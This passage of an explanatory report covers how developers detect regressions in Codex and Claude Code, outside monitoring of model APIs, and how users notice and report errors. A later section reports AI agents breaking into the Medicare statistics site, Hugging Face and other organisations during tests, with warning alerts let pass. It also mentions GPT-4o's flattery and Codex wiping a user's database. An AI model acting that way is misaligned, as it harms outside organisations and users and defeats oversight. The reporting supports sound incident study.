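Public complaints about Codex increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI announced an investigation in late October and published its findings a week later, on 31 October. Using reports from the rebuilt /feedback command and better internal tools for looking them up, its engineers were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day by urgency and likely cause. A separate group spent the week coming up with possible explanations and either ruling each one out or fixing what it found.

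The team also tried to reduce the number of things that could be wrong. Codex had accumulated many feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off for some users without a new release. Sixty independent flags allow more than a quintillion combinations, so two users who seem to have the same product may be running different configurations. Engineers removed over 60 flags and started on another 80. This made later comparisons cleaner, but it could also have removed the cause of some complaints before anyone identified it.

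To search for faults that users had not described, OpenAI trained models to predict, hour by hour, whether people would keep using Codex. The inputs included the model, the software version, the operating system, the time of day, the group of servers, the type of hardware and the user's subscription. If people whose requests went to one type of chip stop sooner than otherwise similar people, that chip may be at fault. But people leave for many reasons, so OpenAI also ran its tests separately on each type of hardware. The tests found slightly worse performance on some older machines. The predictive models gave this finding some support, and OpenAI took the machines out of service.

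The other confirmed problems were also limited:

- When a conversation nearly fills the space the model can read at once, Codex replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. A growing share of sessions used this, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each further compaction. OpenAI changed the method to avoid making summaries of summaries.
- When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This works if nothing interrupts it, but an interruption could leave the user without the file.
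- A bug in a feature that restricts which tokens the model may produce made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. OpenAI believes it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Engineers can't identify a fault from its symptom alone. Users of Claude and Codex both found foreign characters in English text within about two months of each other, but Anthropic and OpenAI traced them to different mistakes.

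Most of the other searches found nothing harmful. Engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model and compared the requests it had sent over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, which they concluded made no difference. Tests of older and newer versions of Codex, of web search and of two months of prompt changes also revealed no cause for the decline.

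In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that small tasks ran for more than 20 minutes, though the code was "notably higher" in quality. OpenAI found that response times had improved overall, but that in a few of the reported sessions the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time at each attempt. Both accounts can be right, because average speed can improve while some tasks take much longer.

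OpenAI concluded that it had "not found a conclusive large issue" to explain a steady decline. It blamed the smaller problems together with changes in how people used Codex, and set up a permanent team to monitor its performance in real use. Complaints continued after the report. One user in *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month* reported that Codex had wiped a local database while debugging. That is a serious failure, but one case can't show that the newer model makes such mistakes more often than the older one.

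### When no single cause turns up

When an investigation ends like this, there may have been no large fault, or there may have been one that the tests could not detect. Anthropic's tests had also found nothing in August, while at least one bug was affecting its users. OpenAI searched more widely and could compare types of hardware, so its result deserves more weight, but its search lasted about a week and it has not published how small a drop its tests could have detected. Several small faults can also create a general impression of decline if each affects a different group of users.

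Complaints may also rise because people have changed what they ask for. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared a model trained on earlier users' requests with one trained on requests from the same period as the test. The first model tended to lose more often as more months passed between its training and the test. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Codex users did change one habit that OpenAI could measure, by connecting more outside tools to it.

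Longer conversations have a similar effect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue even when the tasks did not get harder. The replies remained coherent, so a monitor for incoherent text would have missed the decline. Longer conversations are a less likely cause of the Codex complaints than the more frequent compactions, because OpenAI found that session length had hardly changed over the previous several weeks.

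Finally, users may come to expect more. The best evidence comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, who studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. Visitors vote for one answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The researchers kept only the 1,260,967 votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions. They describe a voter as having a threshold r, the lowest quality that the voter will accept. If the two answers seem to the voter to have quality q₁ and q₂, the vote is "both are bad" when

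max(q₁, q₂) < r

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters had not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, since the better model of a pair won just as often in 2024 as before.

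The trend persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, difficulty and subject of the requests and for changes to the site. It also appeared when they compared each voter's votes over time, although they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They could not tell whether voters had raised their threshold or were looking more closely and noticing more flaws. The voters were people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and the data end in August 2024, so the rate may differ for people who use Claude or Codex at work.

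A thumbs-down is the same kind of judgement as a "both are bad" vote, since neither ranks one answer above another. If users of commercial products become stricter at a similar rate, a model that has not changed will appear to decline to a developer that watches only its ratings. In Chen and colleagues' data, 17 of the 18 fixed models with enough votes would have looked worse. The researchers estimated each month's drift from pairs that did not include the model being measured, then subtracted it. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a clear upward trend in rejections, and it would make sense for a developer to look at those first.

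Rising standards are a poor explanation for the Claude complaints, which spiked on a particular day, because a drift of under two points a month can't cause a sudden spike. They are more plausible as part of the explanation for the Codex complaints, which built up over several weeks, but nobody has tested this. A new model also launched during that period, which may have raised expectations.

Complaints on social media are even harder to interpret. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts and found that posts about OpenAI's models became steadily more negative in the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This trend is consistent with rising standards, but posters knew which product they were judging, and the model behind ChatGPT changed during that time. Chen and colleagues cite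 earlier research that found differences between its March and June 2023 versions on several tasks.

### Checks from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated their own product, chose what to publish and had a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can test part of what such companies claim by checking whether the model behind a service has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply and the logarithms of the probabilities the model had given to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between requests, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large, unusual jumps.

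In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect changes as slight as a single step of further training. Watching one service would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a set of algebra questions. The researchers found 37 suspected changes in live services, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They asked some providers about the earlier ones. Two replied that they could not share details and two did not reply, so nobody has confirmed any of the changes.

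The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. This is weak evidence about Codex, because the OpenAI models they discuss are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, not GPT-5-Codex. They did not cover Anthropic. The method needs a provider that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one.

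Hourly checks would also have been unlikely to catch the start of Anthropic's routing fault. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, so 24 checks a day would have reached a wrong server about once in five days. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text, so outsiders could use it on services that don't share the model's probabilities. The method looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the outputs, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method of its kind. It would still need many requests to find a fault that affects fewer than 1% of them.

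## How long detection takes

Complaints reveal a fault only when they rise clearly above their usual number. How long that takes depends on how many extra complaints the fault causes and how much the daily total normally varies.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, except the two shares of affected traffic, which match those at the start and in the worst hour of Anthropic's August 2025 routing fault.

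Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, draw a complaint. A fault then appears in 0.8% of conversations, or 8,000, and raises their complaint rate from 1% to 6%. Those conversations now produce 480 complaints a day instead of 80, which adds 400 to the daily total. If that total has a standard deviation of 500, meaning it typically lands about 500 above or below its average, the fault raises it by only 0.8 standard deviations. Even without the fault, the total would be at least 400 above average on about one day in five.

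Averaging over several days makes the rise easier to see because high and low days partly cancel out. The standard deviation of an average over n days is 500/√n, while the rise stays at 400 complaints a day. The rise is therefore 0.8 × √n standard deviations. It reaches three when n is about 14.1, so a developer who waits for that threshold needs 15 days. A fault that affects 16% of conversations adds 8,000 complaints a day, which is a rise of 16 standard deviations on the first day.

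The general formula is

Δ = N × s × (c₁ − c₀)

n = (kσ / Δ)²

where N is the number of conversations a day, s is the share that the fault affects, and c₀ and c₁ are the complaint rates without and with the fault. Δ is then the number of extra complaints a day, σ the standard deviation of the daily total, k the number of standard deviations the developer waits for, and n the number of days. Halving the affected share quadruples the wait. The developer would need 4 days at 1.6% and 57 days at 0.4%.

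The formula assumes that days vary independently, but they don't, because a price rise or a bad news story can push complaints up for a week. If each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, detection takes about six weeks instead of 15 days.

It also assumes that the normal level of complaints is known and constant. The share of Chatbot Arena votes that rejected both answers rose by about a tenth of its average each month, even for models that had not changed. If complaints rose at the same rate, the daily total would be 1,000 higher after a month, two and a half times the increase caused by the fault. Frequent releases also disrupt the comparison. Cursor can release a retrained model about every five hours, so it could release 72 versions in 15 days.

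A developer that wants fewer false alarms has to wait longer to detect a failure. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a single daily count gives a false alarm about once in two years. A developer that tracks 100 counts, one for each combination of model, country and type of chip, would get a false alarm about once a week. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would make false alarms rare but lengthen the wait from 15 days to 25.

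The developer can detect a fault sooner by predicting and subtracting some of the variation caused by things like weekends, news and product launches. If complaints were independent events, unaffected by such things, a total of 10,000 would have a standard deviation of only about 100, and the extra 400 would stand out on the first day. The developer can also count a narrower kind of complaint. If 40 of the extra complaints mention foreign characters, and such complaints normally number about four a day, the rise is 20 standard deviations. This doesn't help with a fault that only makes the model seem less clever, because it produces no distinctive complaint to count.

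### Three faults in Claude Code

Most complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were vague in this way. Anthropic began looking into them in early March and published its findings on 23 April. The three changes it blamed were live from 4 March to 7 April, from 26 March to 10 April, and from 16 to 20 April.

The 4 March change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Some users had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long on high that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the new default.

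Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, with a notice at startup and a selector on the screen, but most people stayed on medium. After hearing from more customers, the company reversed the change 34 days after making it. Its tests had measured the loss of quality before release, but could not measure how much users would mind.

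The change of 26 March was meant to save money for people who returned to an old session. Anthropic stores the processed text of a conversation for a while so that Claude doesn't have to process it all again at every step, a technique known as prompt caching. After an hour without activity the stored copy is gone, and Claude has to process the full conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the example of someone who returns to a session of 900,000 tokens and uses up much of their allowance with one message. Anthropic therefore decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when such a session resumed.

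Because the bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning and went on editing files without a record of why it had made earlier edits. If the user sent a message in the middle of a task, Claude lost even the reasoning behind that task. The repeated deletions also made Anthropic's stored copy of the text unusable, so Claude had to reprocess more of the conversation. Anthropic believes this explains a separate set of complaints, about usage limits running out too quickly. Sorting the reports by symptom would have separated these complaints from those about the lost reasoning.

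This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a condition that a test has to create on purpose. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was a message-queue experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

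On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and, because it was wordier than the previous model, added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. A rise in complaints could therefore have come from either the new model or the instruction. Engineers later separated the two by ablation and found the 3% drop on one test.

Small test sets easily miss a drop of that size. Suppose a model passes 70% of 500 coding tasks. If the runs are independent, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points from chance alone, so a real fall of three points is hard to tell from noise. Each version would have to attempt about 4,200 tasks for the fall to reach three standard deviations. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because tasks that are hard for one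 version tend to be hard for the other.

A developer that runs enough tests will find one that drops by 3% through chance, and may mistake that for a real fault. In this case both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately, after it had been live for four days. The engineers found this fault fastest because they were already searching for the causes of the earlier complaints.

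InfoQ also gives two weak pieces of evidence from a Reddit user. The user reported better results after writing a script to counter the instructions, but this was one person's impression without a controlled comparison. The user also claimed that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn them. The quoted phrases differ from the withdrawn text, so they may have been older lines that Anthropic had never promised to remove.

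### A newer model reviews the old code

After finding the deletion bug, Anthropic had its automated reviewer, which uses Claude to look for mistakes in code, recheck the code changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

This suggests that developers could find faults without waiting for complaints by reviewing old changes again whenever a better model becomes available. But the test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about. The company did not publish how many false alarms the newer model raised, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have found this bug too. Access to the related code also mattered, and Anthropic is extending its review tool so the model can read more of it.

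Anthropic was already adapting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release on 16 April, so it had the model at about the time the bug was released. If it had used Opus 4.7 for reviews then and given the model the related code, it might have caught the bug before releasing it.

The company also promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers use, to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to release risky changes gradually. Gradual release can make detection much faster if the developer chooses the first users at random and compares their complaints with everyone else's on the same day. News and weekends then affect both groups alike, so their effects largely cancel out.

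In the invented example, if half the users got the faulty version, they would produce about 200 more complaints a day than the other half. If only chance variation remained, the standard deviation of that difference would be about 100. The developer would then need three days to detect the fault instead of 15, or about seven if only a tenth of users got the faulty version. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but this did not catch its 2025 faults. Comparing groups helps only if somebody counts the complaints from each group separately.

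### What users knew before the company

During the investigation, Anthropic's public statements gave users little reason to think they had found a fault. Its executives first attributed the performance problems to changes made to speed up Claude Code and respond to feedback about token use, and pointed out that the public changelog listed these changes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Some of them may also have stopped sending reports, and Anthropic would then have lost the people most likely to describe the fault carefully.

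The best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had gone from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. An audit like this compares the tool with its own earlier behaviour, so it doesn't depend on who chose to complain or how strict users had become. As InfoQ notes, Anthropic's report does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

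Other figures from the time are weaker. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan does not explain how the team combined these into one figure or what period it covers. She also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so these results give almost no information about whether Claude declined in the spring. OpenAI's models did better, introducing vulnerabilities in about 30% of tasks.

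Anthropic credited the repairs to users who sent reports through the /feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

### A fault that outlasted an investigation

OpenAI's search for faults in Codex in October 2025 missed at least one. Version 0.43, released on 1 October, contained a security measure that, as Codex started up, deleted settings that tell other programs where to find the software libraries they need. Programs that Codex launched could no longer find their fast libraries, and many switched to slow ones without showing an error. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user known as johnzfitch timed one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Some work that should have run on a graphics chip ran on the ordinary processor and was at least 100 times slower.

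OpenAI had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, and found that they performed equally well. The fault affected only computers that relied on certain settings, and OpenAI's test machines probably did not. On 8 January 2026, after connecting the change with a cluster of earlier complaints, johnzfitch sent OpenAI an explanation of the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and a set of measurements. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The fault had been in the product for 99 days.

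This account comes from the person who found the fault, who quotes OpenAI's release notes thanking him for the investigation. The fault can't explain all of that autumn's complaints about Codex, because they started around 15 September, two weeks before it appeared, and because it occurred only in an unusual setup.

### Failures with no user to complain

In all these cases, users could see that something was wrong. But when a company runs Claude Code as one step in an automatic process, its answers may go unread. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality then goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". A possible example from the same discussion is that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, which shows up only in its detailed logs.

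In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during their developers' own tests. Although these were not failures of a released product, the delay before anyone recognised them can be measured in the same way. No customers were using the agents, so there were no user reports. Either the developer had to find the incident in its records or the affected organisation had to notice it.

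The longest well-documented delay involves a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into it early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. It found it by searching back through billions of agent test and training runs.
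- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, agency staff saw the email during a daily check of that inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the website had a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to learn of the incident and another 29 or more to tell the agency, and the public heard 14 days after that.

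OpenAI attributed its delay in telling the agency to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion either, and that Albanese said the government would investigate why. So only OpenAI's records led to the discovery, and nobody had searched them for weeks.

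Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected a break-in by an OpenAI agent before OpenAI did. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which carries a Reuters investigation, dates the intrusion to 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected the break-in and that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading that post, and that its employees found the evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI has said that the Reuters account contains "several inaccuracies" but has not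 named any.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report, which describes a security alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the company's agents, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led it to act sooner. If it recognised the fault on the weekend of 18 July, three weeks had passed since the alert. The monitoring had worked, so the delay came from how staff interpreted the warnings.

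The volume of data made detection harder. OpenAI often runs many tests at once, and people familiar with its training process told Reuters that staff sometimes struggle to keep up.

Anthropic disclosed a similar incident on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of this about three months or more after the earliest test. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also reported that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

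### When reporting deadlines start

Laws on reporting AI incidents limit how long developers can take to notify the authorities after discovering an incident. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally gives makers of high-risk AI systems 15 days after they become aware of a serious incident. Both laws cover only serious incidents, so developers would not normally have to report that a chatbot gives worse answers than it did last month.

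Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of a failure, so they do not shorten detection. Neither law governed OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, but a similar rule with a limit of 15 days from 12 August would have brought the email forward by two weeks. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. Such a rule also gives a developer a small reason not to search its old records, because finding a failure there would start the period.

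### The dated cases compared

The dates in the table come mostly from the companies' own accounts. The number in brackets is the detection delay, or the best estimate of it. For the agent incidents, the third column gives the first sign from outside the developer.

| Case | Start | First complaint or outside sign | Recognised by the developer | Fix | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Within days | 27 April 2025 (3 days) | New instructions 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Users and staff |
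| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Late August 2025 (about 3 weeks) | 4 to 18 September | Users, then engineers |
| Claude, two later serving bugs | 25–26 August 2025 | Late August | By early September 2025 (about a week) | 2 to 12 September | Engineers and users |
| Codex, general decline | Around 15 September 2025 | Around the same time | Investigation from late October 2025 (5 to 6 weeks) | Several small fixes; no single large cause | Users |
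| Codex, deleted settings | 1 October 2025 | Before 8 January 2026 | 8–9 January 2026 (about 99 days) | 9 January | An outside user |
| Creature words in OpenAI's models | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | After GPT-5.4, March 2026 (about 4 months) | Partial, from March | Users and staff |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | 7 April 2026 (34 days) | 7 April | Users |
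| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | By 10 April 2026 (up to 15 days) | 10 April | Users, then engineers |
| Claude Code, word limits | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | 20 April 2026 (4 days) | 20 April | Engineers' tests |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare website | 19 June 2026 | None | By 12 August 2026 (up to 54 days) | Agency strengthening its security by 14 September | OpenAI's log search |
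| OpenAI agent, Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July | 18–19 July 2026 (about a week) | Intrusion over by 13 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude models, misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | By 30 July 2026 (up to 3 or 4 months) | Unclear | Unclear |

In the two cases with the shortest delays, three and four days, the company was already looking closely at the source of the problem. OpenAI was watching the GPT-4o update because it had just released it, and Anthropic's engineers were testing the Claude Code prompt line by line. GPT-4o's flattery also reached everyone who used the new version, so OpenAI didn't have to pick out a small group of affected users.

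More complaints would not have shortened some delays, because the developer had relevant information early and judged that it did not need to act. OpenAI measured the rise in creature words in November 2025 and did not find it alarming. Anthropic knew from the first day that medium effort was slightly worse. OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the test go on. The calculation at the start of this section deals only with counting, so it would not have predicted how long these delays lasted.

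The table is a selected sample, so it can't show how long detection typically takes. It omits faults that no one has detected, which favours those found quickly. Suppose half of all faults take 10 days to find and the other half take 300. A table drawn up 100 days after they all began would contain only the first half and suggest an average of 10 days, when the true average is 155. Companies also tend to publish long accounts when many customers are angry, and have little reason to describe a fault that an engineer found and fixed the same afternoon. Including those quick fixes would lower the average.

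## Errors that users notice and report

Most people who meet an error never report it. They have to see the error, be able to judge that it is one, and mind it. They also need a quick way to report it, and they have to use that instead of simply leaving. Let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of people who meet each condition, counting each time only those who met the ones before it. The share who send a report is then

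p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five shares is one half, one person in 32 sends a report. Because the shares multiply, one very low share is enough to keep even a serious error out of a developer's user reports.

Five symptoms from the incidents of 2025 and 2026 did produce reports:

| Symptom | Could users see it? | Could they judge it? | Did they mind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai or Chinese characters in Claude's English answers | Yes, in a single answer | Yes, at a glance | Yes |
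| Forgetfulness in Claude Code | Only over several turns | Yes, because they knew what had happened earlier in the session | Yes |
| Slowness in Claude Code | Yes, while they waited | Yes | Yes, but many also wanted the better answers that the wait paid for |
| Flattery from GPT-4o | Yes | Partly, since some praise is deserved | Not in the A/B test, but many did after release |
| Goblins and gremlins in OpenAI's models | Only as a habit across many answers | Yes | Seldom the first time |

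Users could recognise all five symptoms without knowing anything about the subject of the answer. Someone who asks about chemistry doesn't need to know any chemistry to see that a Thai greeting is out of place. The table includes only symptoms that led to complaints, so it can't show that every symptom of this kind leads to complaints.

### Seeing and judging an error

When faulty servers put syntax errors into Claude's code, programmers could tell because the programs didn't run. A routing bug in the same month only made Claude's answers weaker, so users had no such test for it.

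Many users are unsure whether they have seen an error. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 39.5% of people who used AI chatbots said they had come across errors or biased examples, and another 24.3% did not know. Asked for details, 55 users described gender or racial bias. One common complaint was that "a doctor and a nurse" became a male doctor and a female nurse in Italian, which any Italian speaker can see in the translation. Only six described errors in serious matters such as law and tax, where the chatbot had cited legal articles that do not exist. A user has to look up the article to discover that. These counts only suggest that users notice errors more often when they are visible in the output, because the question asked about stereotypes as well as errors and because fewer people ask chatbots about the law.

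Users also notice problems more easily than their causes. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a US survey, found that people often mentioned faulty answers but seldom mentioned the decisions behind them, such as how a company had collected its data or what it had disclosed about a model's limits. People who did not use AI mentioned data collection more often than those who did. Developers can therefore expect users to describe what happened on the screen, but have to work out the cause themselves.

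### What people say about mistakes and checking

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Google ran the survey with the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a US non-profit that produces public-service advertising. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues published the results in September 2026 in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Both the models and people's experience of them have changed since the survey.

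The researchers then asked about five kinds of mistake. A majority said AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes up things that don't exist, contradicts experts, ignores instructions, and makes typing or grammar errors. Respondents thought getting facts wrong and contradicting experts were the most common, and 21% said each happens often. They were least worried about typing and grammar errors, which 30% said never happen.

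These answers show which mistakes people expect, which may differ from the ones they have encountered. The question was how often AI makes each kind of mistake, and people who had never used AI were about as likely as users to say that it makes mistakes. The odds of saying that AI often makes mistakes were 4.55 times as high among people who were very or extremely concerned about AI as among those who were not concerned. Experience probably also affects the answers, since the odds were 2.64 times as high among people very familiar with AI as among those who had barely heard of it.

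Respondents answered an open question about whether, why and how they check AI's results. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% described checking at least some of the time, 13% said they always check, and 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the result with another source, such as a search engine, a website or an expert. Others read the answer through for tone or relevance, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. People who did not check said that they trusted AI, that the task didn't matter, or that checking would use up the time they had saved.

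The 75% figure probably overstates how many people really check. Nobody watched the respondents at work. They answered this question after two others about AI's mistakes, which may have reminded them that checking is sensible. Saying "yes" is also an easy way to get through a survey, and 28% said they check without saying how often. Only about a third of those who said they check described comparing the answer with anything else, and just rereading an answer won't reveal a mistake like a wrong date.

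### Minding it

OpenAI has written that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but users will not click thumbs-down on a fault they like. OpenAI released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o partly because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test generally liked it. Users then complained that it was "overly obsequious", in the words of *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

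A model can do well in an A/B test and still draw many complaints after release. The test combines all users' ratings, so a version that pleases 60% of users and annoys 40% can still score well (these figures are hypothetical, as OpenAI has not published the split). Once everyone has that version, the 40% are a huge number of people with reason to complain. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the ratings.

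Users can also lose patience with a model's habit as it becomes more common. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, but the complaints that reached OpenAI were about the model's overfamiliar tone. Those complaints led OpenAI to investigate the tone, and the investigation covered the creature words because a safety researcher at the company had come across a few of them and asked colleagues to include them. By GPT-5.4, users were noticing the creatures themselves.

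Users can dislike both a slow model and the reduced reasoning that speeds it up. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster, most users kept the lower setting. A developer looking only at that behaviour would have concluded that they were satisfied, but their reports showed that many were not.

### A quick way to report it

Nam and colleagues found that the Google programmers they studied seldom clicked the thumbs buttons, though clicking one is about the quickest way to report a problem. They more often showed their annoyance in their next message, with words like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Typing a message takes longer, but it may get the programmer a working answer, while a click brings no immediate benefit.

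This fits an account from organisational psychology that *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on, in which people give detailed feedback when they expect the benefit to outweigh the thought, time and social awkwardness involved. The paper cites WildFeedback, a dataset built with software that searched about a million ChatGPT conversations for feedback and found it in 3.9% of them. People reading other conversations by hand have found feedback in a much larger share, partly because they left out conversations with only one exchange and partly because software misses some feedback. Users' feedback was often too vague to act on, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

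Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users to find out why. They identified four barriers: users lacked common ground with the chatbot and had trouble verifying its answers, communicating what was wrong, and giving enough information. The researchers then built a chatbot interface with six aids to lower these barriers. Twenty people used both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more and better feedback with the aids. The study was small and the participants knew they were in one, so the gain might be smaller among people who just want to finish a task.

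The categories on a feedback form affect which errors users report. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a comparison of feedback features in AI products, found that the multiple-choice options always covered the quality of the answer, such as its accuracy, relevance and tone. Only some forms covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put these below the top level of options. Other products had a separate "Report" button, which users might not think to look for. A user who gets a biased answer may choose "inaccurate" as the nearest option or give up, and in either case the developer will count too few complaints about bias.

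Kelley and colleagues found that people liked statements inviting them to flag wrong or harmful results, and disliked repeated warnings that AI can make mistakes. Approving of such an invitation in a survey takes little effort, so this doesn't show that the invitation would lead more people to flag results.

Making reporting easier can also increase the number of reports when the model hasn't changed. If a developer doubles the share of users who know how to send a report, it should receive about twice as many. OpenAI planned to publicise its rebuilt /feedback command during the Codex investigation, so a rise in reports sent through it could not by itself have shown that Codex was getting worse.

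### Leaving instead of reporting

Some users respond to errors by using the product less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants saw an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

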